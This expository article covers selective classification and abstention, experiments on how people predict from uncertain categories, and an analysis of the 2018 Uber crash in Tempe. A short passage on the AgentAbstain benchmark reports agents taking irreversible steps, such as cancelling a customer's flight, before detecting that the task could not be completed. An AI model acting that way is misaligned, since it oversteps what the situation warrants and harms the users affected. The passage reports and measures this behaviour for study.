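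In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) let a network abstain when the entropy of its probabilities was high. The network classified 92.92 percent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly when it labelled them all. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate below 5 percent with high confidence. The network then labelled 84.82 percent of the test images and got 2.05 percent of those wrong. By these figures, abstention removed about 530 of the 708 errors but also withheld nearly 1,000 correct labels.

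Gogulapati also tried abstaining when an image's features were far from the average for its predicted class, much as a prototype model would. Distance was worse than the other measures at picking out errors, and adding it to them didn't help. The test used one network and familiar kinds of image, so distance could still be useful for unfamiliar objects.

The choice of confidence score can matter a lot. *Know When to Abstain* compares several scores on ImageNet, and the table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for two strong models.

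| Confidence score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Gap between the two highest raw scores | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Best combination with distances to training images | 4.0% | 2.3% |

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) measures how far a new image is from training images that the model got right and from ones it got wrong. But the gap between raw scores can't distinguish a person walking a bicycle from a mattress if the scores are tied for both.

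Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real systems fall short of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Adjusting a network's probabilities to match its actual accuracy helped little, because this mostly leaves the order of the images unchanged. The adjustment still matters for Chow's rule, which compares the probability with a fixed threshold. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the order most.

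Abstention also became less reliable when the test images differed from the training images, for instance because they came from another hospital. The networks then often assigned wrong labels with high confidence.

### Poor evidence and vague boundaries

Abstention works well for a pedestrian in a blurred image, because a second look will usually settle the case.

For a person walking a bicycle in plain view, a second look may settle nothing. Suppose no labelling rule covers the case, and 60 percent of reviewers would call the person a pedestrian and 40 percent a cyclist. If the system answers "pedestrian", a randomly chosen reviewer will agree 60 percent of the time. If it instead passes the case to one reviewer, the chance that a second reviewer agrees with the first is only

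$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

Referring a borderline case to a reviewer takes up the reviewer's time and produces a label that other people are less likely to accept. A large panel could find the majority answer, but the system already had that answer.

Reviewers can help more with such cases if they have the authority to make rules. Once someone decides that people pushing bicycles count as pedestrians, the system can apply that decision to later cases without another review.

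### Does a "don't know" option help people?

People might avoid contradicting themselves about vague cases if they could recognize them and decline to judge them. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".

In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Some statements concerned categories, such as "An olive is a fruit". Others concerned general knowledge or the students' own lives. Half the students could answer only true or false. The others could also say they were not sure, and were told to choose true or false only if they were completely certain.

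People have more ways to change their minds when there are three possible answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers grouped "not sure" with "false" and counted how often people stayed on the same side. They then grouped "not sure" with "true", counted again and averaged the two results.

| Statements | Consistency, true or false only | Consistency, "not sure" allowed | "Not sure" answers repeated |
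|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| Categories | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| Own life | 88% | 86% | 53% |

The extra option made people more consistent about facts but not about categories. It also made little difference in a larger experiment with 62 students and 132 category items, where consistency was 83.2 percent without the option and 83.6 percent with it. In the first experiment, some students switched between complete certainty that a statement was true and complete certainty that it was false. This happened with 7 percent of the category answers and 3 percent of the general knowledge answers.

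Hampton and colleagues explain the difference by what people find in memory. Someone who has never learned how many men have walked on the moon finds nothing relevant either time they are asked, so they are unsure both times. When asked whether an olive is a fruit, people always find something relevant, and they compare the total evidence with a threshold. A "not sure" option replaces one unsteady threshold with two, so a person's answer can still change from one time to the next. If this is right, people should consistently answer "not sure" about things they have never heard of, for example when asked whether a euglena is an animal.

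The researchers could not draw a representative sample of facts or categories, so the two sets of statements might have differed in other ways. But the result for facts held with new statements, and also after the researchers allowed for how evenly each statement divided people.

An "unclear" option should help annotators when they lack a fact, such as whether a distant figure has a bicycle. It will probably help much less when they can see everything but the class itself is vague, because the same annotators would mark a rather different set of images as unclear if they repeated the work.

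### Abstaining where people disagree

Developers can instead measure disagreement across many people. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, did this with the CIFAR-10 labels that Peterson and colleagues had collected from about 50 people per image. If $q_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$, and $y$ is the image's official label, its label uncertainty is

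$$1 - q_y + \max_{k \neq y} q_k$$

An image that everyone labels the same way scores 0. An image that 60 percent of people call a cat and 40 percent call a dog scores 0.8 if its official label is "cat" and 1.2 if it is "dog".

Zhang and Evans studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They found that label uncertainty greatly affected the accuracy of the best networks of the time, on both ordinary and altered images. They concluded that abstaining on uncertain images was a promising way to make systems more robust.

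This early suggestion has a practical difficulty. A system in use can't look up 50 people's answers to a new image, so it would have to predict their disagreement, perhaps with a network trained on soft labels.

### Unequal abstention

A confidence threshold tends to reject atypical members of a class more often than typical ones. For example, a network might score people on ordinary bicycles at 0.95 for "cyclist" and a recumbent rider at only 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the system labels the ordinary riders and rejects the recumbent one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same problem in decisions about people. Models are often least certain about groups rare in their training data, so abstention can increase existing disparities.

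Atypical cases can also get confident wrong labels. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

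On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, labeling only 50 percent of the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 percent. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the models abstained more.

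The reason is easiest to see from the *margin*, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the label is wrong. Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Share of the group labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
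| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the second group, the model is usually wrong, and its most confident answers are wrong even more often. Abstention removes the low-confidence answers, which include many of the right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad family of symmetric distributions. They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstention improved accuracy in all of them. This remedy requires developers to know which groups matter and to label them in the training data.

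Later papers disagree about whether abstention can make decisions fairer. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) compares methods for predicting people's income, and those that never abstained did best on five of six measures of fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), however, cites a proof that a classifier can't always meet some fairness criteria if it has to decide every case. The paper proposes judging small subgroups consistently with the larger groups that contain them, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. Such a system would not reject recumbent riders just because it had seen few of them.

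### Language models with no suitable option

Language models can sort cases into categories described in a prompt, and can ask questions before deciding. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent for a bank that asks customers about their problem and then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive.

Questions work well when a fact is missing. But if a caller tricks a customer into reading out a passcode and then uses it to make a payment, questions may not settle whether this is a scam or a fraud. The case has features of both, and the bank has to decide in its policy which one it is.

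Models that can decline don't always do so. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid.

| Model | Correct answers to the original questions | Invalid choices after the removal | Invalid choices on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
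| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column shows that models chose wrong options even on questions they had solved in every earlier run, so ignorance of the answer was not the main reason.

The prompt also offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a model should answer if its probability $p$ of being right satisfies $4p - (1 - p) > 0$, or $p > 0.2$. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 moves this threshold to 0.11 or 0.33, but Kim and Jung found that these changes made almost no difference. Explicit instructions helped more. When the prompt included a warning that there might be no valid option, GPT-5 mini's rate of invalid choices on questions it had always solved fell from 23.5 to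 12.8 percent.

Small vision-language models can do much worse. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) includes a test with pictures of birds and dogs in which "none of the above" was the correct option out of four. When the other options didn't name the species or breed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly less than 4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

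Agents that act can also decline too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing bookings or files. In each pair, an agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask for clarification, for instance because the instruction is ambiguous or two records conflict. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

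The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 scored below 50 percent. Some agents took an irreversible step before they detected the problem. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight, find that no suitable replacement exists and only then report that it can't complete the request. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

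Newer models may do better than these. The multiple-choice tests also used cases where every remaining option was wrong. Declining could be harder when something partly fits two options, since either answer would seem reasonable.

### What makes abstention safe

A system can safely decline to label a case if someone can take it over in time and nothing harmful happens while they decide.

A queue of medical images can meet these conditions. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) simulates a system that passes radiologists the images it is least certain about and doesn't count those images as diagnosed. The patient can normally wait for the radiologist's answer, and the referral mainly takes up the radiologist's time. The queue must still be short enough for somebody to read. At the coverage in Gogulapati's experiment, a clinic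 with 1,000 images a day would send about 150 to its radiologists.

Medicine also has a good way of handling results that remain unclear after an expert has looked. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies abstention to screening for cervical cancer. Screening laboratories already have a class called "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance". A common next step after this result is a test for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Knowing whether the virus is present is more useful for deciding on treatment than knowing whether the cells looked normal, so doctors can proceed even if experts would never agree about the slide.

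A moving car rarely meets the conditions. At 15 meters per second, it travels 60 meters in the four seconds a remote operator takes to look at the scene and respond. Waiting is dangerous, as the one-second delay before braking at Tempe showed, but braking hard every time the system is unsure could cause a rear-end collision.

In Chow's terms, abstaining is then about as bad as a mistake, or worse, so his rule is to give a label even when every label has a low probability. But the car can slow down without a label while its sensors collect more evidence.

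## Predicting and acting when the category is uncertain

When a car can't classify something, how much it should slow down depends on what the thing might do next. Categories help predict this, because a pedestrian at the roadside is more likely to step into the lane than a parked car is to pull out. When the category is uncertain, a system can base its prediction on every category that is still possible or on only the most likely one.

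### Anderson's rule

In 1991, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a model in which people use all the possible categories. If $F$ stands for the features someone has observed and $j$ is a feature they want to predict, then

$$P(j \mid F) = \sum_k P(k \mid F)\, P(j \mid k)$$

Each category $k$ makes its own prediction, which counts in proportion to the category's probability.

Suppose that a shape at the roadside is a car with a probability of 0.6 and a pedestrian with a probability of 0.4. A car in that position has a 0.02 chance of entering the lane in the next few seconds, and a pedestrian has a 0.5 chance. The rule gives

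$$0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.212$$

A system that keeps only the top label, "car", predicts 0.02, which is less than a tenth of that. This is *single-category reasoning*, which means predicting from the most likely category as if it were certain.

The two predictions lead to different actions. Suppose that a collision has a loss of 1,000, braking has a loss of 50, and the car will hit anything that enters the lane unless it brakes. With only the top label, driving on has an expected loss of $0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$, which is less than 50, so the car drives on. With the mixture, the expected loss is 212, so the car brakes. This applies the reasoning of Chow's rule to actions instead of labels.

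Braking is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of something entering the lane is above 0.05. If $q$ is the probability of a pedestrian, this happens when

$$0.02\,(1 - q) + 0.5\,q > 0.05$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.0625. The car should therefore brake even if it is 93 percent sure that the shape is another car.

### Children's drawings and real-estate agents

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross began testing in 1994 whether people predict in this way. They showed people sets of colored shapes, each set supposedly drawn by a different child, and asked about a new drawing. Murphy, Chen and Ross used the same design in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (2012). Suppose Federico drew seven squares, four red and three blue, and Cyrus drew four squares, all blue. The experimenter mentions a new square and asks which child most likely drew it, how likely that is, and what color the square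 is.

Someone who considers only Federico will predict that the square is red, but seven of the 11 squares are blue. People usually chose Federico as the child who had drawn the square and put the probability at about 65 percent, so they knew that Cyrus might have drawn it. Most still gave the answer that fitted Federico alone. In one earlier experiment, only 7 of 47 people consistently gave answers that fitted both children, while 22 consistently gave answers based on one child.

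Some answers that seem to combine the two children's drawings are probably mistakes. Murphy and colleagues checked this by removing both critical colors from the second child's drawings, so that nobody had a good reason to choose the first child's less common color. People still chose it 12 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the normal version. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of answers truly combine categories.

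Stories about everyday categories gave similar results. *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Category-Based Induction* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) describes a story in which a stranger is most likely a real-estate agent but might be a cable repairman or, in another version, a burglar. Readers estimate how likely he is to pay attention to the sturdiness of the doors. A burglar would care more about the doors than a repairman would, so the burglar version should get higher estimates. In most conditions of these experiments, the less likely category made no difference to the estimates.

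Murphy and colleagues tried several ways to get people to use the second category in the drawing task.

| Change to the task | Answers that fit both categories | Same task without the change |
|---|---|---|
| People write down a probability for every child | 69% | 34% |
| The experimenter states both probabilities | 32% | 47% |
| Both children are equally likely | 48% | 47% |

The most surprising result came from the equal case, where most people rated their chosen child's probability at exactly 50 percent, yet about half the predictions used that child's drawings alone. When one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of the 16 participants favored the upper one.

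When people were asked only about the less likely child, the share of predictions that fitted that child alone rose from 7 to 57 percent, even though people still considered the other child more likely. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people use whichever categories they have in mind, and that few apply a general principle of combining them. When people chose among written explanations of how to predict, 45 percent of their choices were for single-category reasoning and 35 percent were for combining the categories.

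This suggests that people who supervise a classifier may not use the 40% chance of a pedestrian even when the screen shows "car 60%, pedestrian 40%".

### Dangerous alternatives

People pay more attention to an unlikely category if it is dangerous. Zhu and Murphy (2013), in *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, gave 31 students short stories. In one story, a doctor tells Brian that his sore throat is probably a minor infection. The doctor also mentions a small possibility of a cold in one version and of throat cancer in the other. The students estimated how likely Brian was to need surgery and to have a fever.

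Predictions that fitted the dangerous alternative, such as surgery, were 10.4 percentage points higher when the story mentioned that alternative rather than the neutral one. Predictions that fitted the neutral alternative, such as fever, were only 2.9 points higher when the story mentioned the neutral one, and that difference was not reliable.

We can use Anderson's rule to estimate how much weight the students gave each alternative. In a pretest, other people rated the matching features about 55 to 58 points more likely under one alternative than under the other. A shift of 10.4 points therefore implies a weight of about 0.19 for the dangerous alternative, and a shift of 2.9 points implies about 0.05 for the neutral one. Brian's doctor gives no figures, so we can't say which weight is more accurate.

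Zhu and Murphy suspect that these group averages mix students who considered the alternative with others who ignored it. The predicted features were also unpleasant in the dangerous versions, so the effect might depend on the thought of surgery as well as cancer.

Danger can also make people reject a category. When Zhu and Murphy rewrote the stories so that the dangerous category was the most likely, students accepted it as the most likely only 34 percent of the time. Many decided that Brian had a cold or an infection, although the doctor had said he probably had cancer.

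In the driving example, the collision penalty of 1,000 already accounts for the danger of hitting a pedestrian. A developer who also raised the probability of "pedestrian" because pedestrians are vulnerable would count that danger twice.

### Catching, looking and answering in words

People could think for as long as they liked before answering questions about the drawings and stories. Chen, Ross and Murphy compared this kind of considered answer with a fast movement.

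The students first learned four categories of moving shapes. Two-thirds of the squares belonged to Category 1 and one-third to Category 2. Half of the Category 1 squares moved towards 1 o'clock and half towards 5 o'clock. Everything in Category 2 moved towards 1 o'clock for some students and towards 5 o'clock for others, so a preference for one direction could not explain the results.

Someone who considers only Category 1 has no reason to favor either direction, so their guesses should average out at 3 o'clock. By Anderson's rule, the probability of 1 o'clock is

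$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Guesses in that proportion would average 20 degrees from 3 o'clock, on the side that Category 2 favors.

In the catching task, a square appeared in the middle of the screen, vanished for a moment and then moved off the edge in under half a second. Students had to touch the square with the cursor, so it helped to move the cursor in advance. On average, they placed the cursor 11.6 degrees towards Category 2's direction. The shift was 16.8 degrees for students who had 0.8 seconds to prepare and 6.4 degrees for those who had two seconds, although this difference was not quite significant.

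Another group named the square's category, rated how probable that category was, and then gave the square's direction as a time on a clock. Their answers did not reliably shift towards Category 2's direction. When they had named Category 1, their answers shifted 32.5 degrees away from it. Many answered 5 o'clock, apparently because only Category 1 had squares that moved in that direction, although just a third of all squares did.

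The difference also appeared within individuals. Of 34 students who did both tasks, 27 leaned further towards Category 2's direction when catching than when answering.

In a later study, *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2016), the students did not need to think about direction at all. They watched a striped shape pass behind a ring and said whether its stripes had changed their tilt. Just before the shape came out, they were looking on average 7.5 degrees towards Category 2's direction. This seems not to have been a deliberate strategy, because other students, who had only watched examples of the task, thought they would look almost exactly midway between the two directions.

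Naming the category first made the students rely on that category alone. Their gaze shifted by only 1.0 degree after they named Category 1 and by 13.0 degrees after they named Category 2. The difference between the two shifts was only marginally significant, but it fits the findings from verbal predictions. The students received no new evidence between naming the category and looking. Forcing a single label has a similar effect on software, because a program that receives only "car" cannot take the pedestrian into account. The test car in Tempe, for instance, based its path predictions on the object's current label.

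Even in the catching task, most students did not aim between the two directions. Chen and colleagues classified 29 of the 42 as probability matchers, who chose one direction on each trial and varied their choice from trial to trial. Their average position across trials reflected both categories.

This would be a poor policy for a self-driving car. If it treated the roadside shape as another car 60 percent of the time and as a pedestrian 40 percent of the time, its expected loss would be $0.6 \times 212 + 0.4 \times 50 = 147.2$, compared with 50 if it always braked.

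### Do people use the categories at all?

A simpler way to predict the color of a new square is to count the colors of all the squares and ignore who drew them. In the example with Federico and Cyrus, this method also predicts blue. Some of the people who seemed to combine information about the two children may therefore have ignored which child drew each square.

A 2005 experiment suggested that people combine categories when they must answer quickly. *Speeded induction under uncertainty* (2010) found in two further experiments with fast answers that people's predictions followed how often features occurred together, regardless of category.

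Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that another laboratory found this kind of counting in 98 percent of predictions, far more than they had ever seen. They can't explain the difference, because both the displays and the student populations varied. In their own experiment with written explanations, only 4 of 40 choices were for ignoring the children. That is weak evidence about what people do, because the students in the eye-movement study could not report where they would look. The case with two equally likely children is better evidence, because many predictions fitted only the child the person had arbitrarily chosen.

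Whether people predict from categories or by counting features seems to depend on how they receive the information. Griffiths, Hayes and Newell studied what leads to each strategy in *Feature-based versus category-based induction with uncertain categories*. Chen and colleagues report that, in that study, people who had learned the categories beforehand generally used them, while people who could see all the examples tended to count features.

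The eye-movement study tested this by leaving the squares' directions unchanged but making the other shapes in Category 2 move the opposite way, so that the category as a whole favored neither direction. If students were tracking squares, they would still have looked towards the squares' usual direction. Their average gaze stayed near the middle, as expected if they were using the categories. This made their predictions worse, because two-thirds of the squares still went one way.

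Anderson's rule would make the same mistake. It assumes that, within a category, the features already observed tell us nothing more about the feature to be predicted. The exact version keeps $F$ in the last term:

$$P(j \mid F) = \sum_k P(k \mid F)\, P(j \mid k, F)$$

When a pedestrian is facing the road and leaning forward, a system should use the chance that someone in that posture will step out, rather than the chance for pedestrians in general.

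Konovalova and Le Mens (2016, *Predictions with Uncertain Categorization*) point out that with separate values such as colors, the exact version always gives the same answer as ignoring the categories. For the blue square, it gives $\frac{7}{11} \times \frac{3}{7} + \frac{4}{11} \times 1 = \frac{7}{11}$, which is the share of squares that are blue. So they used continuous measurements, because simple versions of the strategies then give different predictions.

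Their participants studied graphs of two invented hormones in blood samples from rats and mice. They were then given the level of one hormone in an unlabelled sample and predicted the level of the other. If they ignored the species and used the overall trend, their predictions would follow a straight line. If they used only the more likely species, their predictions would jump at the point where the two species were equally likely. Under Anderson's rule, their predictions would change smoothly around that point. Anderson's rule fitted best for 64 percent of the 28 participants, and each of the other two models fitted best for 18 percent.

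In a second experiment, where the two hormones were also related within each species, the exact version was the best fit for between 63 and 72 percent of participants. This included groups that first had to judge which species the sample came from, so naming a category doesn't always lead to single-category reasoning. In *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) again found that Anderson's rule did better than both alternatives when features were unrelated within categories.

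Lewandowsky explains in *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* that participants produced these results by committing to one species in each answer and predicting the hormone level that went with it, not by blending the two. They considered both species only in the sense that they chose the more likely one more often, much like the probability matchers in the catching task.

### Choosing an action

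People might be more careful when they have to choose an action. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (2014) tested this with stories and tables of probabilities. In one story, a professor can't remember whether a student is a science major (65 percent likely) or a business major, and has to decide which book to bring.

| Book | Useful to science majors | Useful to business majors | Overall, 65% science | Overall, 95% science |
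|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 65% | 3% | 43% | 62% |
| Jones | 41% | 78% | 54% | 43% |

Smith is the better book for a science major, so it is the better choice when the student is almost certainly one. Jones is the better choice when the student's major is this uncertain.

In the first experiment, people chose the option that was best across both categories 56 percent of the time when the category was uncertain. Two later experiments added a third option, so that the option with the best overall chance was not the best for either category alone. People chose it 70.4 percent of the time, a much better result than in most of the drawing experiments. But other participants also chose it 33.5 percent of the time when the category was 90 to 95 percent certain and another option was better. They may have averaged the numbers in the table without weighting them. Jones has a higher plain average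 than Smith, whatever the student's major is likely to be.

The right option for a car can also be one that is best for neither category. Suppose slowing down carries a loss of 25 and prevents 90 percent of the collisions that would happen if the car drove on. The table shows the expected losses.

| Action | Certainly a car | Certainly a pedestrian | Car 0.6, pedestrian 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 20 | 500 | 212 |
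| Slow down | 27 | 75 | 46.2 |
| Brake | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A self-driving car that settles on a label before choosing an action will either drive on or stop. It will never just slow down, even though slowing down has the lowest expected loss when the label is uncertain.

### Passing on the whole distribution

Developers can't copy a single human standard, because people combine categories in some tasks, ignore the less likely one in others, and sometimes combine them when they shouldn't. Software can use all the categories at once. A classifier can pass all its class probabilities to the program that predicts movement, which can weight the prediction for each class by its probability and add the results every time.

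*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that programs forecasting the paths of road users typically use only each user's most likely class, even though perception systems often provide probabilities for all classes. The paper's method, HAICU, uses these probabilities, which significantly improved its forecasts when classes were uncertain.

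The sum is only as accurate as the probabilities in it. Suppose an overconfident network gives the roadside shape 0.97 for car and 0.03 for pedestrian, although 40 percent of such shapes are pedestrians. The predicted chance of entering the lane is then $0.97 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.5 = 0.034$, and the car drives on. Passing on the full distribution has not helped, because the 0.03 for pedestrian is below the 0.0625 at which braking becomes worthwhile.

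The probabilities also have to be about what the system needs to predict. If a network gives a person walking a bicycle 0.4 for "cyclist" because annotators disagreed, that doesn't mean the person has a 40 percent chance of moving off at a cyclist's speed.

Averaging predictions across categories can also mislead. If a distant figure is equally likely to be a pedestrian moving at 1.4 meters per second or a cyclist moving at 5, the average is 3.2, a speed that neither is likely to have. The planning software needs both predictions, with their probabilities.

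Even accurate class probabilities may not be enough for a compound entity. A weighted average can never be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest:

$$\min_k P(j \mid k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(k \mid F)\, P(j \mid k) \;\le\; \max_k P(j \mid k)$$

Suppose that three seconds after entering a lane, a pedestrian has a 0.3 chance of still being in it and a cyclist has a 0.05 chance. Someone pushing a heavily loaded bicycle is slower than most pedestrians and takes up more of the lane, so the chance might be 0.6. A weighted average of the pedestrian and cyclist predictions cannot exceed 0.3. As with Hampton's pet fish, the combination has properties of its own, and a developer would have to learn them by observing people pushing bicycles.

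## Driverless cars and road users that fit no single class

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The software in these cars had no prediction that suited a person crossing this way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records, which show how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

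### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 meters per second) in the right-hand lane of N. Mill Avenue. The woman was crossing from the left with the bicycle at her side.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software predicted movement. It gave each object it detected one of four labels: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Most labels came with a goal, such as travelling along the lane for anything labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software also used an object's past positions, but it stopped using them whenever the label changed.

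| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between staying and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
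| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and in its path |

The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds, she had begun to enter the car's lane. The software predicted that she would stay still, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. After another 0.3 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

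Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

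When the second was over, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and its design did not allow full braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the past positions mattered

Past positions are how a system works out an object's speed and direction. Suppose that lidar measures a position ten times a second, with a standard error $\sigma$ of 0.1 meters each time. A speed calculated from two successive scans, $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds apart, has a standard error of

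$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t} \approx 1.4 \text{ meters per second}$$

which is about walking speed. A straight line fitted to 11 scans, covering one second, gives a much better estimate:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1.1}} \approx 0.1 \text{ meters per second}$$

Four seconds ahead, the first estimate could easily be wrong by 5 or 6 meters and the second by about 0.4 meters. A system that discards its measurements every few tenths of a second never produces the second estimate, so it has to rely on whatever the label implies.

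The most damaging moment may have come while the label was steady. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 meters to stop if its braking builds up at Uber's limit of 5 meters per second cubed to a maximum of 7 meters per second squared. Based on the speeds in NTSB's table, the test car was that far from the woman roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The software had labelled her a bicycle since 2.6 seconds before impact and predicted that she would travel up the left lane with the traffic. It had only a few tenths of a second of usable position data to weigh against the goal it had assigned her with that label, although the sensors had been tracking her across the road for three seconds.

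Passing along several labels at once would not have fixed this, because until the woman was in the car's lane, every label the software gave her implied that she would either stay still or follow the left lane. Anderson's rule, which weights the predictions of all possible categories, would have averaged two wrong predictions. "Other" was also a poor fallback label, because many of the things it covers do move.

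### The other causes

The correct label, "pedestrian", would not have supplied a goal either. The NTSB found that Uber's design made no provision for jaywalking and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. However, the software could extrapolate from a pedestrian's observed speed if it kept detecting a pedestrian, so a steady label might have been enough to predict the pedestrian's path, even without a rule for people who cross mid-block.

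When the one-second delay began, the car could no longer stop in time, but the delay probably made the collision worse. The car was about 22 meters from the pedestrian and moving at 43 mph, and even full braking applied instantly would have needed 26 meters to stop it. Immediate braking under Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast. With that change, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, which pedestrians are far more likely to survive. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

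Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. The NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo's features removed a layer of protection.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as her failure to watch the road and the driving system because of her phone. NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least lessen the impact.

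The final report lists several contributing factors. Uber had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators badly and did too little to keep them attentive when the automation worked well. The woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not supervise testing closely enough.

The software's unstable labels appear in a separate finding rather than in the statement of probable cause. That finding was that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limits, including its inability to classify the woman and predict her path. Leaving the labels out of the probable cause makes sense for a test car, whose software people expect to fail sometimes and whose operator is there to catch the failures. It is less reassuring for cars with nobody behind the wheel, where the same failure would have no human backup.

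### Uber's repair and its simulation

Uber changed the software before resuming tests on public roads in December 2018. The new version predicted an object's path from all of its past positions, even when its label had changed, and from the goals associated with its current label. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake hard to make a crash less severe, and kept the Volvo's own safety systems on.

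Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

That would have been more than enough time to stop. But the company was simulating the crash it most needed to fix, and the new software included other changes. The new software also labelled the woman correctly, so the simulation did not test whether keeping past positions would have been enough if the labels had still been wrong. A better test would have forced the old sequence of labels on the new software.

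Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but at that point it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, and its software doesn't have to predict as far ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

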